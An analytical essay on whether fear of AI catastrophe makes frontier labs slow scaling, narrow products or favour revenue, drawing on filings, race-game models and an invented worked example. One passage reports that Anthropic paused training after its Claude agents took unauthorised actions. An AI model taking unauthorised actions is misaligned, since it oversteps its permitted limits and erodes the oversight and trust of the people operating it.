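# Does fear of catastrophe change what AI companies spend on? Slower scaling, narrower products and the pull of revenue

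## What does the claim say, and what would show it to be true?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Several of the people who run these companies warn that such models could one day kill a great many people. Some observers expect this warning to affect what the companies spend money on. They reason that a company that believed it would train stronger models more slowly, sell more focused products, and put its money into earning revenue from the models it already has.

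By the summer of 2026 talk of slowing down was common. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that urged the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Pacing means holding development back so that safety work can keep up, rather than racing, or developing at full speed. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the signatories conceded no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". In September, three days after OpenAI began releasing its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved the safety problems well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Axios set remarks like Pachocki's beside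 a complaint from Alex Bores, a New York legislator, that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite.

Companies' statements are therefore weak evidence. What they do with their models, chips and money is better evidence, but it has to be interpreted carefully, because companies slow down, specialise and chase revenue for many reasons unrelated to catastrophe.

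### What the companies are afraid of

Catastrophic risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass harm. This could happen if someone misuses a model, for example to build a weapon, or if a system acts outside human control.

Definitions of catastrophic risk differ in how much harm they require. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* required hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or the severe harm or death of "many individuals". The revised *Preparedness Framework* kept the economic threshold but specified the death or grave injury of thousands of people. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets a much lower threshold, requiring death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary of the act, lists the routes to harm that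 count: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, crimes an AI system commits autonomously, and loss of control. A model that might cause a $2 billion accident would meet the California definition but fall far short of OpenAI's, so two companies can both cite "catastrophic risk" and mean very different amounts of harm.

OpenAI's document is a safety framework, a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards.

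Some individuals at AI companies do seem to fear catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI systems do what people intend, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

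It is harder to tell whether a company as a whole is afraid. In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public. The filing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks. The rocket and AI company SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 pages in its own filing, according to Boston 25 News (*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). But disclosure rules push every company toward long lists of risks, and Jay Ritter, an expert on stock listings, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi read the same document and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

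Evidence of fear has to come from one set of facts, such as what leaders say, what companies commit to in their frameworks and what their testers report, and evidence of changed behaviour has to come from another. If slowing down were the only accepted proof of fear, the claim would be impossible to refute, because a company that kept racing would not count as afraid.

### How an AI company spends its money

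AI companies spend heavily on computer chips to train models and to run them. Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. RL (reinforcement learning) training comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks. Scaling means making models more capable by using more computing power, data and training. Inference means running a trained model, whether for a paying customer or for the company's own researchers.

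Training and inference use the same scarce machines. Anthropic told investors that it may be unable to train competitive models or serve its customers adequately if it cannot secure enough computing power, or fails to direct that power "effectively across our workloads".

Customers pay part of the bill and investors cover the rest. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity and earned $4.6 billion in revenue, according to Wall Street Journal figures that thezvi quotes. Companies often describe their sales as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that earns $2 billion in one month has a run rate of $24 billion, even if it booked far less over the past twelve months. Anthropic's customers mostly pay by use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, as NDTV Profit pointed out in *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, so chips that stand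 idle during a pause still cost money.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is also legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against both the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

### Three predictions

The claim contains three predictions: slower scaling, narrower products, and spending that favours revenue over the next model. A company's behaviour can fit one prediction and contradict another.

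Slower scaling means that a company trains stronger models later, or with less computing power, than it would have without the fear of catastrophe. A company that doubles its training budget when it would otherwise have tripled it has slowed down, even though it is spending more than last year. A two-week pause hardly counts if the company then catches up. Holding back a finished model is not evidence of slower scaling, because the training is already over.

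"Narrower products" is the slippery one, since people use "narrower" in at least three senses:

- A single field of use. The company builds, say, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and can do nothing else.
- Fewer product lines. The company goes on building general models but closes its video app to concentrate on software for businesses.
- A weaker or restricted version of a general model. The company sells a model that refuses to write attack code, or lets only selected users have the model or some of its abilities, which is a restricted release.

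OpenAI restricted its launch of Astra by offering the model to businesses first, so that they could deal with their own vulnerabilities. Semafor, in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), compared this to Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model.

These changes affect the danger in very different ways. A protein model cannot run a hacking campaign. Closing a video app leaves the general model as dangerous as before, and may free chips for training a stronger one. A restricted release keeps a model away from most would-be attackers, but the model can still misbehave inside the company that made it.

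The share of money, chips and staff devoted to earning revenue matters more than the amount, because revenue grows at any company that is doing well. But even the share is hard to interpret when revenue depends on new models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. A company in that position cannot put revenue ahead of the next model for long, because its future revenue will come from that model. Selling and training compete for chips over a few weeks, but over a year sales fund training and training produces the models to sell.

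Fear could also make companies scale faster. Willison (2026) quotes Pachocki calling the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Thezvi reads Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. If a company trains faster because it is afraid, that counts against the claim, even if the fear is sincere.

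### Other reasons to do the same things

A company that needs cash or wants to list its shares has good reason to drop products that lose money and show investors rising revenue. Anthropic started its listing in June 2026, just as business customers were starting to balk at the price of AI, as Axios reported in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). If it had cut a product that month, financial pressure would have been enough to explain the decision, without any fear of catastrophe.

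A shortage of computing power can make a company look cautious. If it lacks the chips to serve everyone, it may offer its best model only to a few large customers, and the public can't tell this apart from a release restricted for safety.

Law is a third possibility. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework to explain how its safety practices match legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). By July, the US government had approved the latest models from both OpenAI and Anthropic before their wide release, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). If an authority asks for a delay, the company's own fear may have had no effect. Liability is harder to classify. Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company that holds back a model because a disaster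 would bankrupt it fears both the disaster and its financial cost. It seems fair to count that as fear of catastrophe, as long as no law required the company to hold the model back.

Customers may simply want what safety-minded companies sell. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's argument that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster. Axios's *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead over its competitors largely to its early focus on business customers, which helped it commercially whether or not safety was a motive.

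Disappointing research is the hardest cause to see from outside. If a large training run produces a model barely better than the last one, the company may stop the run, use the chips to serve customers and describe the decision as caution, and only its own staff would know the real reason.

Several of these causes can act at once. The useful question is whether the company would have done the same thing without the fear.

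### Five tests

One test is whether the change followed a safety finding. Anthropic's pauses in 2026 appear to pass it. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company stopped some training and some cybersecurity evaluations after its agents had taken unauthorised actions. But timing alone is weak evidence, because a company that wants a delay for other reasons can usually find a worrying test result to justify it.

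A step is stronger evidence that fear changed a company's spending if it left the company worse off, through lost sales, idle chips or ground lost to a competitor. If the step pays for itself, fear isn't needed to explain it. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic acknowledged to investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of competitors that go without them. It also wrote that it might have to withdraw or retrain released models "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Both are warnings about possible losses, which are weaker evidence than losses that have already happened.

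If less worried companies did the same in the same month, a chip shortage or a new rule probably explains all of the changes. Ranking companies by worry is difficult. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, grades their safety practices. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing marks, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But the grades measure companies' conduct, which is partly what the claim is trying to explain. Matching behaviour also does not rule out fear, because a scare that hits every company at once could make them all cautious.

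Testing the claim requires knowing where the freed resources went. Chips from a paused training run can go to safety research, paying customers or a different training run, and in the last case the company has not slowed much. Companies rarely return them to the supplier. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to pay for much of its cloud computing "regardless of actual usage", a phrase quoted in the Wall Street Journal's report on a draft of the S-1.

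Evidence is stronger when an outsider can check it. A blog post announcing a pause is only the company's word. A stock-market filing is somewhat better because investors can sue over false statements, but Anthropic's carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy.

### The tests on an invented case

Suppose a made-up company, Calder, has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 for training and 40,000 for customers. It plans to sell a newly trained model to everyone from 1 April. On 3 March its testers find that the model can break into the control systems of water plants. A week later Calder announces that only thirty security firms will get the model for the first ten weeks, and that it has paused the training run for the model's successor, which was using 30,000 chips. It gives safety as the reason for both decisions.

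The finding came before the decisions, as it must have if fear caused them. But in February Calder's supplier had warned that the machines for a general launch would arrive four weeks late, so fear can explain at most six of the ten weeks. A general launch would have brought in about $50 million a week, against $10 million from the security firms, so Calder gave up roughly $240 million over those six weeks. Law is a poor explanation for Calder's restraint, because a competitor with no safety framework put an equally capable model on open sale in April and no authority objected.

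The training pause is weaker evidence for the claim. Within days Calder had moved 25,000 of the 30,000 chips to another training run and the remaining 5,000 to serving existing customers, so its training chips fell from 60,000 to 55,000, or about 8 percent. Outsiders could confirm the restricted release with the security firms, but they could get the chip figures only from Calder or a leak. Fear very probably delayed and restricted this release, which narrowed the product in that one sense, but it barely slowed scaling. Although 5,000 chips went to paying customers, Calder ended the spring with less revenue than it could have had.

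## When would a profit-seeking company slow down out of fear?

A company that cares only about profit can still have a reason to slow down, because a bad enough disaster would end its profits too. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how likely the disaster is, how much the company loses by waiting, and what its rivals do in the meantime. Several researchers have modeled these factors mathematically. Their models help show what has to be true before fear alone would slow a company down, but they can't predict what Anthropic or OpenAI will do next year, because nobody can measure most of the quantities involved.

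### A race with a finish line

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster.

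Building a working AI is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. Watching another team succeed is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and minds a rival's success as much as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n evenly matched teams, that cost is ε/n. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost:

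s = μ / (en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose total safety.

More teams make the race more dangerous. Each team is less likely to win, so it expects to bear less of the risk it creates, while its gain from cutting safety stays the same. With μ at 1.5 and e at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.75, which gives a 25 percent chance of disaster, while five teams choose 0.3, which raises the chance to 70 percent.

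Information about capabilities also raises the risk. The chance of disaster rises from 25 to 50 percent if each of the two teams learns its own capability, and to 52 percent if both capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking fewer precautions. When capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety according to its lead over the second team, so it takes very few precautions when that lead is narrow.

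Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to both results. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little. Extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to be the best of many.

The teams in this model choose once and cannot respond to each other, but companies watch their rivals for years and can change course, which could make restraint easier.

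### Two companies that can change speed

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each choose, at every moment, a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full racing). Safety, which could mean research on controlling AI or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

A disaster can happen only while the more capable company is above the level that safety has reached, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. The hazard rate, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet, depends only on how far that company is above the safety level.

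A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability advances. Since α is larger than β, both companies' profits grow when they advance together, at a rate of α − β a year at full speed. Each company discounts future profit at a rate r, which is larger than α − β.

Now put both companies exactly on the safety boundary, with equal capabilities. If they pace, both advance at speed g, profits grow at g(α − β), and there is no risk. A stream of profit that starts at 1 a year is worth 1 divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate, so

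value of pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

If they race, profits grow at the full α − β, but the companies now face a hazard, λ. A constant hazard reduces the value of future profit just as a higher discount rate would, because a company collects next year's profit only if it survives until then:

value of racing = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the number under its line is no larger, that is, when r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ. The discount rate cancels out, which leaves

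λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the yearly profit growth that the companies give up by pacing, so they prefer to pace when the yearly risk of losing everything is at least that large. If the hazard rises as the companies get further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

With the invented values α = 0.5, β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and r = 0.4, the cutoff is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.15 a year. Pacing is worth 1 / (0.4 − 0.15), or 4 times current annual profit. At a hazard of 0.05 a year, racing is worth 6.7 times current annual profit, so the companies would much rather race. At a hazard of 0.30, racing is worth only 2.5 times current annual profit, so they would rather pace.

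At a hazard of 0.15 a year, two companies that raced for ten years would have a 78 percent chance of disaster. At 0.05 the chance would still be 39 percent, but racing would be far more profitable than slowing down. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade equals a hazard of a little over 0.01 a year. With these numbers, a company that shared his belief and cared only about profit would not slow down at all.

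The result is less extreme with other numbers. If safety advanced at 0.9 of full speed, the cutoff would fall to 0.03 a year, or about 26 percent over ten years, because pacing would then slow the companies' growth very little. Even so, the example shows how someone could sincerely fear a catastrophe and still run a company that races.

### Why both may race when both would rather pace

A company also has to consider a rival that will race whatever happens. If the company paces alone, its capability grows at g while the rival's grows at full speed, so its profit grows at only gα − β. While it keeps its lead, pacing alone is better than racing only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 in the example.

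The cutoffs 0.15 and 0.25 divide the possibilities into three zones. An equilibrium here is a pair of plans in which neither company can do better by changing only its own plan.

| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 39% | 6.7 | 4 | Racing |
| 0.15 | 78% | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 0.20 | 86% | 3.3 | 4 | Either |
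| 0.30 | 95% | 2.5 | 4 | Pacing |

Below the lower cutoff, agreements to pace forever do not hold. A company that breaks the agreement and races earns at least the racing value whatever its rival does, which is more than it would earn by pacing. Above the upper cutoff, joint racing does not last, because the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

Between the cutoffs, either pacing or racing can last. At a hazard of 0.20, both companies would be better off pacing, but they may race anyway. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different numbers, in which the leader is on the safety boundary and its rival is a little behind. If the rival will also pace once it catches up, the leader does better by slowing down and is worth about 0.37 times its initial profit rate. If the rival will never slow down, the leader is worth 0.3396 times that rate if it slows until the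 rival draws level, and 0.3448 times if it races from the start. The leader therefore keeps racing, though the gain is only 1.5 percent, because slowing would mean losing its lead in return for a short period of safety.

The threat of a new race can help two companies keep to a slower pace. Each can go slowly as long as the other does, and if either speeds up, both can race from then on. But at least one company has to believe in the arrangement before it can start.

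The zone where both outcomes are possible is (1 − g)β wide. If a rival's progress did not hurt a company's profits, β would be zero and the zone would disappear. The more easily customers can switch to a better model, the more often two frightened companies could end up in a race that neither wants.

The model also implies that fear is hard to detect from companies' behaviour, because a trailing company that develops at full speed may be just as worried as the leader. A company that is behind creates no danger until it reaches the front, so it races to catch up under both of the strategies that Fudenberg and Koh compare, and only the leader ever has a reason to wait.

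Fear can also come too late to make companies pause. During a pause, existing models remain dangerous until safety catches up, and the companies give up growth. In the worked example with a hazard of 0.30, two evenly matched companies would pause only if safety could catch up within about fifteen months. Otherwise they would keep racing, even though disaster is almost certain in the long run.

### Models that rivals cannot see

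AI companies build models that outsiders see much later, if at all. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a delay between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals learn of the capability only at deployment, which is also when it starts to earn money and create danger.

During the delay, a company can promise to pace, race in secret, and build a lead before its rival notices. By the time the rival responds, the lead is permanent. Between the two cutoffs, joint pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. In the worked example, the formula allows a delay of about two and a half years when the hazard is 0.20, but only about five months when it is 0.16, just above the lower cutoff. If the constant hazard exceeds the upper cutoff, pacing can last however long the delay is.

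Undeployed models are not necessarily harmless. Without the assumption that they are, a company that secretly races would have more to fear from its own model. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by having internal research tracked inside companies by outside evaluators, such as METR, which evaluates frontier models.

This is compatible with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that information raises the danger, because the information serves a different purpose in each model. In theirs, teams learn how strong a rival is and use that to decide, once, how much to gamble. In the later model, the two companies learn whether a rival is keeping its side of an arrangement, and can respond if it isn't.

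More transparency doesn't always help, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) studies two companies that can each stop only once, and permanently. The danger there comes from developing new technology, so it ends when both have stopped. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that the other will follow. If they find out slowly enough, they may race until there is a disaster.

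They then let each company suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each company is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

The July paper opens with remarks made in January 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Hassabis answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. The heads of two companies between the cutoffs might talk this way, but it is also easy to say when nobody expects every competitor to pause.

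### Most of the cost falls on other people

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a disaster costs a company only its future profits, and the company ignores the deaths and damage. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies would find it easier to pace themselves if they took some of that harm into account.

In the worked example, at a hazard of 0.05, racing is worth more than pacing by 2.7 times the company's annual profit. If the company also had to pay for the harm a disaster did to everyone else, each dollar of that harm would add about 11 cents to the expected cost of racing, at the same discount rate. The company would then prefer pacing once the harm exceeded 24 times its annual profit. For a company earning $10 billion a year, that would be $240 billion, roughly the scale at which harm starts to count as catastrophic under OpenAI's framework.

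But the racing company is worth only $67 billion in this example. Even if the law made it liable for all the harm it caused, it could not pay more than it had, and other people would bear the remaining losses. Racing can therefore make financial sense for a company even when society would be much better off if it slowed down.

Executives would presumably rather not die in a catastrophe, and some may care about strangers too. If a company slows down when the danger is far below the level at which doing so would make financial sense, these motives become a more plausible explanation.

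### What people did in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online, paired them up, and asked each one to play a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, players chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps.

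Choosing Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against an opponent who chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 against one who chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest by then won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

A winner or tied player could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the game. The more often they had chosen Unsafe, the more likely the setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. In the 90 percent group, two players who always chose Unsafe for nine rounds could expect about 7 points each, while two who always chose Safe would get 59. But it was still tempting to choose Unsafe just once, because doing so against an opponent who always chose Safe would win the whole prize, with only a 10 percent risk of losing it.

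The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, from the second round onward. Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent when it was either 60 or 90 percent. The gap between the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, and the other two was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers had predicted in advance that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found no sign of it. They had also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict the player's choices, but it did not.

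The opponent's last move was a better predictor. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it too were about 2.4 times as high in one analysis and 1.8 times as high in a more detailed one. In a third analysis, which gave each group its own baseline, the effect was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. So some of the apparent copying may reflect differences between aggressive and cautious pairs.

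The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first move. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they explored these patterns only after their main predictions had failed.

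The experiment gives some reason to doubt that a bigger personal risk makes competitors more careful. It is much weaker evidence about fear of catastrophe, because the setback could not hurt a player who lost the race, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's models a disaster ruins both companies. The players were also strangers with two minutes for each decision and a couple of pounds at stake, while a company's board has more time and much more at stake.

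### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is a mistake even for the likely winner. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of thinking. They write mainly about governments, but much of their argument also applies to companies.

Supporters of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the other side does, even though both would be better off if they both held back.

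Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a joint race from 2 to 1 because they think supporters underestimate the danger. Even if AI follows its owner's intentions, the owner could still misuse it, and a frightened country could still start a war to keep a rival from getting it. Racing also gives safety researchers less time. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to work with each generation of models. And a company or country that needs to win may be unable to stop when its own tests show that it should.

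They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. A small lead might not be decisive, and rivals could steal the model or sabotage the project.

With these numbers, a company does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back. If the rival races, racing gives 1 and holding back gives 0. Racing is therefore never the worse choice, so the paper's case for holding back depends on the company being able to change what its rival does.

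A supporter of racing would object that if the rival is going to race anyway, most of the danger will exist whatever you do, and holding back merely lets the rival win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this objection themselves. They take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race, but they reply that nobody can be certain of this, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too. Governments can also negotiate agreements, check that others are keeping them, and punish those who don't.

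In 2025 they denied that a race to AGI was under way, pointing out that staff still moved between leading labs and that many companies published their models openly. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) wrote that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They warned that a race could end with a rival ahead, a war, or humanity losing control of AI.

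The reply is less convincing for companies. A company cannot inspect a rival's data centres or impose sanctions on it. It can show restraint and hope that others follow, but it may lose customers in the meantime.

For a leading company that counts only its own profits, "they will do it anyway" is a good argument against slowing down as long as the hazard is below Fudenberg and Koh's upper cutoff, (1 − g)α. Above that, the leader should slow down for a while even if its rival won't, because the leader's own progress creates the danger until the rival catches up.

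### No choice between research and products

In all of these models, a company makes a single decision, how fast or how safely to develop AI, and has no budget to divide. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, development costs nothing, so a pause frees no chips or staff, and a company can increase its profits only by becoming more capable. The company can't spend more on selling its existing model, close a product or build a narrower one. It also can't pay for faster safety research, because g is fixed. The models are therefore relevant to whether fear slows scaling, but not to whether it changes what companies sell or how they divide their money.

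The omission also affects the answer about scaling, because a real company that paused a training run could use the chips to serve paying customers. Suppose this raised its profit by a quarter for as long as it paced. In the worked example, pacing would then be worth 5 times current annual profit instead of 4, and the hazard at which two companies would prefer pacing to racing would fall from 0.15 to 0.10 a year.

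## Why might fear move spending toward revenue or narrower products, or away from them?

By 2026, an AI company that paused training could cover the cost of the pause by using the freed chips to serve customers. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that computing capacity costs an AI company about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, while Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt that served customers. When OpenAI first served GPT-4, customers paid less than it cost to run the model, so their payments could not have covered the cost of a pause.

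There is also a safety argument for the same move. Customers have spent months finding the faults of a model already on sale, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model still in training will be able to do. But this argument has limits. Singh points out in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that testing can reveal failures but cannot prove that no serious ones remain. Giving an old model more chips also means running more copies of it for more people, some of whom may want to misuse it.

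### How far would fear move the chips?

Take Calder again, the invented company with 100,000 chips. Suppose that both of its uses for chips have logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of the chips adds the same amount of value. Research on stronger models has a weight of 60 and serving customers has a weight of 40. If research gets a share x of the chips, Calder wants to make this sum as large as possible:

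60 ln(x) + 40 ln(1 − x)

A little more computing power is worth 60/x in research and 40/(1 − x) with customers. Calder does best when these values are equal, because otherwise it could gain by moving chips to the use where they are worth more. The values are equal when x is 60/(60 + 40), so research gets 60 percent.

Now suppose Calder's board decides that research is worth 30 percent less than it had thought, because a stronger model might cause a disaster. The weight on research falls from 60 to 42, and its share of the chips falls to 42/82, or about 51 percent. Roughly 8,800 chips move from research to serving customers.

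That shift is modest, given that the board has cut the value it places on research by nearly a third. The cut would have to be almost four-fifths to bring research down to a quarter of the chips.

Growth can easily hide a shift of this size. Dario Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that the industry's computing capacity was roughly tripling every year. If Calder's capacity also tripled, a year later it would have about 154,000 chips in research instead of 180,000, still more than two and a half times as many as it started with. At that rate, the board's fear would delay each increase in research computing by about seven and a half weeks.

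This result depends on customers wanting the extra chips. Suppose they can use only 40,000 at a price worth charging. Moving another chip from research to customers would then earn nothing, while keeping it in research would still be worth 70 percent of what it was before, so all 60,000 research chips would stay where they are. Even a far more frightened board would make the same choice, unless it decided that leaving the chips idle was better than using them.

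The example also assumes that customers stay whatever Calder does. If many would leave within a year without a better model, and keeping them is worth 18 on the same scale, the figure for research rises from 42 to 60 and its share returns to 60 percent. (If the board also discounts those sales by 30 percent, because they depend on the dangerous new model, they have to be worth about 26 to have the same effect.) Anthropic looks a lot like this version of Calder, since most of its revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old.

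Fear could also make safety research more valuable. If the original 60 consists of 50 for stronger models and 10 for safety research, and fear cuts the first by 30 percent and doubles the second, stronger models end up with 37 percent of the chips, safety research with 21 percent and customers with 42 percent. An outsider who could see only the total for research would see it fall from 60 to 58 percent and might conclude that fear had made no difference, even though the computing power for stronger models had fallen by more than a quarter.

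| Calder's situation | Research | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 60% | 40% |
| Fear cuts the value of research by 30% | 51% | 49% |
| Same fear, but customers can use only 40,000 chips | 60% | 40% |
| Same fear, but customers leave without a new model | 60% | 40% |
| Same fear, and safety research becomes twice as valuable | 58%, including 21% for safety | 42% |

### Demand may decide before the board does

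Amodei described a similar economic model on the podcast. His imaginary company spends $100 billion a year on computing. Half of that serves customers, who pay $150 billion, and the other half trains new models, which leaves a profit of $50 billion. He also assumed logarithmic returns. Raising the training budget from $50 billion to $70 billion would pay for a model only 1.4 times as large, so the company might do better to spend the extra $20 billion on serving customers or hiring better engineers. He therefore thought companies would settle on a training share of computing far from both 5 percent and 95 percent.

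But in his account demand, more than the companies themselves, determines the split, because they reserve data centres a year or two ahead. If customers want less than the company expected, the spare capacity goes to research, and the company trains stronger models at a loss. If customers want more, "research gets squeezed" and profits rise.

This makes the effect of fear hard to see in spending figures. A company with booming sales might move chips out of research even if it isn't worried about catastrophe, and a worried company with poor sales might end up with more research capacity than it planned. Fear could have more influence when the company orders its chips, but money matters a great deal then too. Amodei said that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of its competitors, and he kept returning to the danger of bankruptcy. A company that buys enough computing for a trillion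 dollars of revenue would go bankrupt if the revenue arrived a year late.

Patel thinks the leading companies now earn enough from customers to pay for much more training. A megawatt that costs $10 million and earns $50 million leaves $40 million, enough to pay for four more megawatts of training. If it costs $15 million, the surplus pays for a little over two. At those rates, the 8,800 chips that Calder moved to its customers could pay for 20,000 to 35,000 more the following year. That estimate is probably too high, because $50 million is the top of Patel's range and later customers usually pay less than early ones. Even so, a company that turns to revenue out of fear may slow its training this year and speed it up next year, unless it has decided in advance to spend the money on something else.

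### Systems that can do less

Fear could also change what a company builds. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that advanced AI did not have to be a single agent with long-term goals. He proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of systems that each do one narrow task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and computing power. Together they could do almost anything, including developing new services. But a failure in the translation system would produce a bad translation, and developers could test that system without worrying that it might damage something like a power grid.

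A frightened company could follow Drexler's plan by selling many specialised products. But many customers want a system that will do a whole job, which might involve reading documents, writing code and sending emails. Specialised products have to be connected to do that, and a system that connects them well starts to look like a general agent. Drexler also expected AI services to automate much of AI research, so his plan was not meant to slow AI development.

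Confining a system to one field gives it fewer ways to do harm, but the harm can still be severe. A model that knew only virology could not attack a bank, but it might help someone start a pandemic.

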